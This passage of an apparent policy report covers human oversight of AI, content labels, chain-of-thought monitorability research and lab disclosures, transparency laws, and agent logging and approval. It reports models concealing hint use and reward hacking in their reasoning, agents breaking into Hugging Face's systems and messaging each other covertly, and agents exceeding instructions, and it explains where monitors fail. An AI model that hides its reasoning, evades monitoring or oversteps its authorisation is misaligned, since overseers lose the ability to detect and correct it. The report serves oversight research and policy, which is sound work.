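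Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own actions, and suitable intentions. A stop button provides power and an instruction manual provides some understanding, but the recruiter with 54 seconds per application lacks the time to use either. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes building distrust into the institution, for example by having several people decide together and making overseers justify their decisions.

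Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act handles automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, but awareness is a weak defence, and much of the bias arises from workload and working conditions that the deployer controls. They suggest the technical standards should draw on research about how people work with AI.

The standards could make Article 14 testable. Before the retail chain relied on its recruiter to oversee the tool, it could add 20 strong applications with wrongly low scores to her pile and count how many she caught. If she caught only two, her oversight would be ineffective, and the chain would have to give her more time, review a random sample of rejections without showing the scores, or stop using the tool. The logs required by Article 12 would help if they recorded her decisions, because a recruiter who agrees with the tool 399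 times out of 400 is probably not checking it. These checks would come close to meeting Green's demand for evidence, though without the public review.

### What labels do to readers

The Commission says that Article 50 will help people recognise AI and reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Experiments suggest that labels do more to help people recognise AI than to reduce that risk.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to judge news headlines in 2024. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision. A newspaper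 that disclosed using AI to shorten a correct report would therefore lose trust undeservedly. The code's separate icon for partly altered content may reduce this loss of trust if readers learn what it means.

The wording of a label also affects what people take it to mean. In 2023, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various labels described. People applied "AI-generated" to AI content whether or not it was misleading, but associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content. A viewer who sees the code's deepfake icon on a harmless video, such as the chief executive's welcome, may conclude that the company is trying to deceive them.

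Labels seem to have much less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on a 101-point scale, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Labels may matter more for headlines because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas an argument persuades by its content. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested videos that showed a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

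Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers believed the unmarked false ones more. Similarly, if most honest companies label their deepfakes, a fraudster's unlabelled video could look more genuine. Machine-readable marks are meant to catch such videos, but a fraudster can use software that adds no mark or try to remove the mark.

Chatbot notices can still be useful. The loss of cooperation measured in the experiments on bots has to be weighed against the user's need to know that she is talking to a machine so that she can decide how far to rely on it. Labels on content are harder to justify as protection against manipulation. They are better understood as information about origin, which readers may reasonably want even when it does not change their minds.

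American states have passed narrower disclosure laws, some more specific than Article 50. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use undisclosed bots to deceive others online in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's 2024 law, narrowed a year later, requires businesses to disclose AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law applies when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires the same reminder for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Article 50 requires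 notice at the first interaction, which suits a customer-service chat but may not be enough for someone who talks to the same companion for a year.

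## Language models and agents: proposals to keep their reasoning readable

Article 50 requires that users be told they are talking to a machine, but not how far they can rely on what it writes. The duties in the earlier cases that might help mostly fit products built for one job. A cockpit warning light or a sepsis score has an intended function, so its maker can write instructions for it and test it with the people who will use it. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, may draft a will, explain a blood test and write software for the same person within an hour. Its developer cannot foresee every use, let alone test each one with representative users.

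The network itself is hard to interpret because it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have traced parts of what happens inside these networks, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged that this work would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable way of overseeing models. A model can explain an answer when asked, but the explanation comes from the same network and may not match what produced the answer. If a bank copied a model's explanation of a loan refusal into its notice to the applicant, it could be giving her false reasons.

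Researchers have therefore turned to the text that many models write before they answer, called the chain of thought. A model asked whether a patient can take two medicines together might first write out what each one does, look for interactions, and correct a mistake about the dose before replying. If this text is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answers, people can use it to oversee the model without deciphering the network.

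### How faithful the written reasoning is

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers test this by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the text mentions it, because they cannot simply compare the text with the network's calculations.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested whether the chains of thought of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a user's opinion, an answer left in the question's metadata, or a remark that someone had obtained the answer improperly. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged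 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that did not acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did, so a long, careful argument was no sign that the model had acknowledged it.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the hints changed answers in 10,276 cases. Individual models acknowledged the hints in their texts between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's size affected this rate less than its family and training did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%).

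These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young used three methods to classify the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so a small difference between two studies means little. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained acknowledgements, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A user who sees only the answer therefore learns much less about what influenced it than a developer who can read the reasoning.

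Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

The hint experiments may understate how useful written reasoning is for oversight. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it, but a long plan is hard to carry out without notes. In logic puzzle tests reported by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, which suggests that written reasoning is more informative about what an overseer most wants to know. However, Chen's team found evidence against this. When training rewarded models for exploiting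 a loophole, they learned to exploit it but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### The 2025 proposal to preserve it

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, proposed in July 2025 that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, a property they called monitorability, and try to preserve it. Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness, because a model's written reasoning can leave out part of its actual reasoning and still reveal that the model is about to do something harmful.

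Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. For each piece of text it writes, a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. An early layer can use a result from a late layer only if the model writes that result down and reads it again. Any long series of steps must therefore pass through the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but this tendency is less reliable. Korbak and colleagues also report that models exploiting a flaw in a test have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

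They gave several reasons why models' reasoning may not stay readable. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error, rewarding right answers however the model reaches them, which can make the wording of the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. If developers reward reasoning for being short, polite or harmless, it may stop showing what drives the answer. Training the final answers to please people can have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers. New network designs may also let a model take many more steps before it has to write anything.

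Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the "system cards" that accompany new models, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer could still accept some loss of monitorability, for example if a training method made a model much safer, but would have to measure the loss first.

They made no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company whose customers read every line would want the text to look safe and avoid embarrassment, and training it to look safe could make it less informative. Showing users the reasoning might therefore reduce what overseers can learn from it, a problem that did not arise with the displays on robots.

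### What the laboratories have reported since

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) turned part of the proposal into an industry norm. The forum, whose members include the main American developers, asked companies to publish evaluations and, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". OpenAI had already described its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI became the first company to report, when releasing a model, how much reading the reasoning helped a monitoring program.

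That July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time.

Six weeks after that disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote there. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that it had started monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools.

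OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, that measured part of this change. The institute gave models competition mathematics problems and did not let them write any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that would take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that would take about 3.6 minutes. Astra can therefore do between eight and nine times as much mathematical work, measured in human time, without leaving any text to read. The institute could generally follow the reasoning Astra did write, but found it more compressed than before, with more unclear phrases. The summaries that customers receive in place of the full text were also unreliable, with up to 80% missing in some long tests.

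The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute result. The institute had little time and could not test the model on long tasks with tools, so it made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Such a design would weaken the long-division argument, since the model could do more of the calculation without writing it out.

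OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 proposal. At the Astra launch, he said the company would not accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would hold off on scaling until it regained confidence, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise unless it publishes that level.

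Other developers have reported less change. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than past models but that its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, although its internal tests show unfaithful reasoning becoming less common in them.

Davies and Bearman compared what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose one or two things to report for each. Davies worked on the report as a research fellow in Cambridge, England, and Bearman is at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

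| Condition | What developers would report | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for hard tasks | Access to the full text, and details of the network's design, for qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |
| People can read the text | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial at all three |
| The text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial at all three |
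| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful actions it misses | Partial at all three |
| Reading the text helps | How much better a monitor does with the text than with the model's actions alone | Full at all three |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible, because at least one company has reported on each. By their own count, though, no company has reported fully on the first four. The companies also use different tests, so a buyer or regulator cannot compare their results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for scoring the legibility of reasoning text with any capable model, which could serve as a common method. Google DeepMind already reports legibility in the form that Davies and Bearman propose.

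### Proposals to make readable reasoning a requirement

Most proposals would require companies to publish evidence, but not to keep the reasoning itself readable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends independently verified reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest series of steps a model can take without writing anything a person could read. If each layer counts as one step, a 100-layer network has a depth of about 100, and looping the information through the layers four times would raise it to about 400. The reports would cover every internal model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, because a company can abandon a design more easily before release. Verifiers could interview employees without seeing the design, and employees would have a way to report false claims.

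Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, also wants companies to let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability about twice a year. It wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against readability, which would put Pachocki's "certain level" in writing.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind go further, according to Davies and Bearman's summary of their proposal. A developer that moves away from written reasoning would have to show that its model is no harder to monitor, and commitments or possibly regulation would preserve transparent designs. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited Astra's reduced monitorability as a reason for the mandatory independent audits in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. No country appears to require a model's reasoning to be readable,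 and there is no international agreement on the subject.

A legislature could cap opaque serial depth, which would be easier to check than a duty to be "explainable", a word that governments disputed in the weapons talks. But nobody knows what depth is dangerous, and engineers might later find a safer design that exceeds the limit. Korbak and colleagues similarly warned against firm commitments to preserve reasoning in its current form. For now, a duty to measure and publish this depth seems better supported than a cap, and the results would show whether a cap is needed.

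Cost is the objection companies are most likely to act on. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), monitoring its own systems costs OpenAI about 20% in computing. Keeping reasoning in words may also mean giving up a faster or more capable design. Davies and Bearman think each company may hesitate to keep reasoning readable if its competitors do not, and that shared reporting would reassure them. Pachocki has also said he wants to prevent a "race into unmonitorability". OpenAI reported the decline for Astra, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway, so publicity alone did not prevent it. Davies and Bearman consider only American companies, and an American rule would leave foreign competitors free to drop readable reasoning.

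Readable text can also reassure people falsely. Korbak and colleagues warned that when a model does not need to write its reasoning down, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness, that the reader may not judge the reasoning well enough. A panel of three language models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. It classified 42% of the analyses correctly, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, it rejected only four of 34 wrong analyses. It unanimously accepted one in which the model had invented a flaw by misunderstanding how a standard function finds the end of a piece of text. Two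 human experts given the same material agreed with each other much more often than the panel agreed with either of them.

A second test by Li and colleagues shows why the last row of the table above matters. A monitor with access to the reasoning identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answers. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the reasoning text had helped. A company could truthfully advertise that monitor as accurate, and a regulator who did not ask for the comparison would credit the reasoning with a benefit that the test had not shown.

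Monitoring also affects users' privacy. A model working on someone's tax return or divorce will repeat the details in its reasoning, where the monitoring program will read them. If the program flags something, a person may have to read the conversation. Companies can avoid this problem when producing published test scores by using invented tasks, and outside reviewers can do much of their work the same way, but watching for misbehaviour in ordinary use means reading real conversations. A law that required such monitoring would need to limit who may open a flagged conversation, for what purpose, and how long the company keeps it.

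### Duties on developers to publish

Several laws already require developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks of their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's more closely. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply.

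| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Much the same | All providers of general-purpose models, with safety duties only for the most capable |
| Safety documents go to | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office |
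| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising the assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and they must report to the state some cases in which a model deceives them to get round controls or monitoring. The law sets no standard for how readable a model's reasoning should be, so a company whose safety case depends on reading that reasoning decides how much to publish about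 it.

European regulators can see more than the public can. According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU code must send the AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This helps outsiders check a company's conclusions. But TNW also points out that when a model's reasoning is no longer in text, only the inputs and outputs remain. The code mentions techniques for making chains of thought transparent, but only as one example of a safety measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but the duties in the Act still apply to it.

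The American state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported in June 2026 that this effort had stalled in the courts. The same article describes a bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use the models.

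The draft would require more of developers than California does. Besides publishing safety plans and the results of risk assessments, large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. These duties would expire after three years along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

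Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that software industry groups backed the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among those opposing the freeze. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Anthropic circulated its own bill in the autumn. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, argued that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly and only with a very strong federal standard, and that common rules make sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino and replies that the bill fell well short of such a standard.

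Replacing several state disclosure rules with one federal rule would probably lose little and make reports easier to compare. The House draft would have a larger effect on readable reasoning. The freeze would block a state law requiring it, because such a law would regulate how companies build models, and none of the reported federal duties would replace that law.

### Identifying agents and recording what they do

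The disclosures described so far concern the model, but a person or business dealing with an agent needs to know about a particular action. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, email or a payment system, to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in the firm's email, checks them against orders and makes bank transfers.

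Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents carry identifiers, that companies monitor them as they work, and that their activity be logged. If a bank received a transfer request, for example, an identifier would show that it came from an agent rather than a bookkeeper, which model and company were behind the agent, and whom to contact if something went wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work in early 2026 on how agents should prove their identity and what their users have authorised them to do.

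The OpenAI incident suggests that identifiers need to be verifiable. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate with one another. If agents had to present a credential that websites could check, the owner of an active site could have blocked them or reported them to the company, though nobody would have been checking on an abandoned one. An agent's developer can require the credential for the tools it supplies, but other websites would have to refuse agents that lack one, which might also shut out harmless programs.

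A useful log for the payment agent would record the firm's instructions, each invoice as the agent read it, every tool it used, each approval and the version of the model. If the agent paid a forged invoice, the firm could find out whether the agent had misread a number, followed an instruction hidden in the invoice, or done what the bookkeeper told it. The chain of thought would help, but it may leave out what caused the payment, so investigators should not rely on it alone. The record of actions and their times is more dependable, provided the agent cannot alter the log.

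Logs raise the same questions of access and privacy as a robot's recorder. Blumenthal cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI gave outside investigators data on only one week of its agents' activity. In the payment example, the log would contain much of the firm's correspondence, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The firm could keep the full log and give the model's developer only the entries needed to investigate a failure. That would protect the correspondents' privacy, but the developer might not learn of a fault that affected many firms.

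### Approving actions without reading them

Developers and governments also rely on people to confirm an agent's most consequential actions. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI recommended this in 2023, but warned that a user without enough time or context might approve actions blindly. Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, likewise recommends that organisations decide which actions need a person's approval. The agent then has to recognise when to ask. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator, its first agent for browsing the web, asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have.

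People quickly get used to agents' requests for permission. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. New users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. A company could test this by planting requests that users should refuse and counting the refusals.

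Older research on phone apps gives more reason to worry. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions that Android apps requested at installation, and 3% could answer three questions about what they meant. An agent's request can be harder to judge than an app's, because it may concern a command that the user could not have written. Explaining the request in fluent prose might not help, because explanations in the medical experiments often made people accept bad advice as readily as good.

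Asking less often would probably work better than explaining more. Suppose the payment agent handles 40 invoices a day and receives one forgery every 60 working days. If it asks about each payment, the bookkeeper sees 2,400 requests for every forgery. If it asks only about large sums, new suppliers and changed bank details, she might see two requests a day, or 120 for every forgery. Most forgeries would be among them because a thief has to supply a different account number. The agent can then show her the old and new account numbers side by side and ask her to ring the supplier on a number the firm already had.

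Firms can also limit what an agent can do. Anthropic found in internal use that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84%. It has since added a mode in which another model reviews actions in place of the user. This reduces requests, but the reviewing model missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, so it cannot replace limits on the agent's access. For the payment agent, the bank could cap the daily total and hold transfers to new accounts overnight, leaving time to cancel a payment the bookkeeper had approved without reading.
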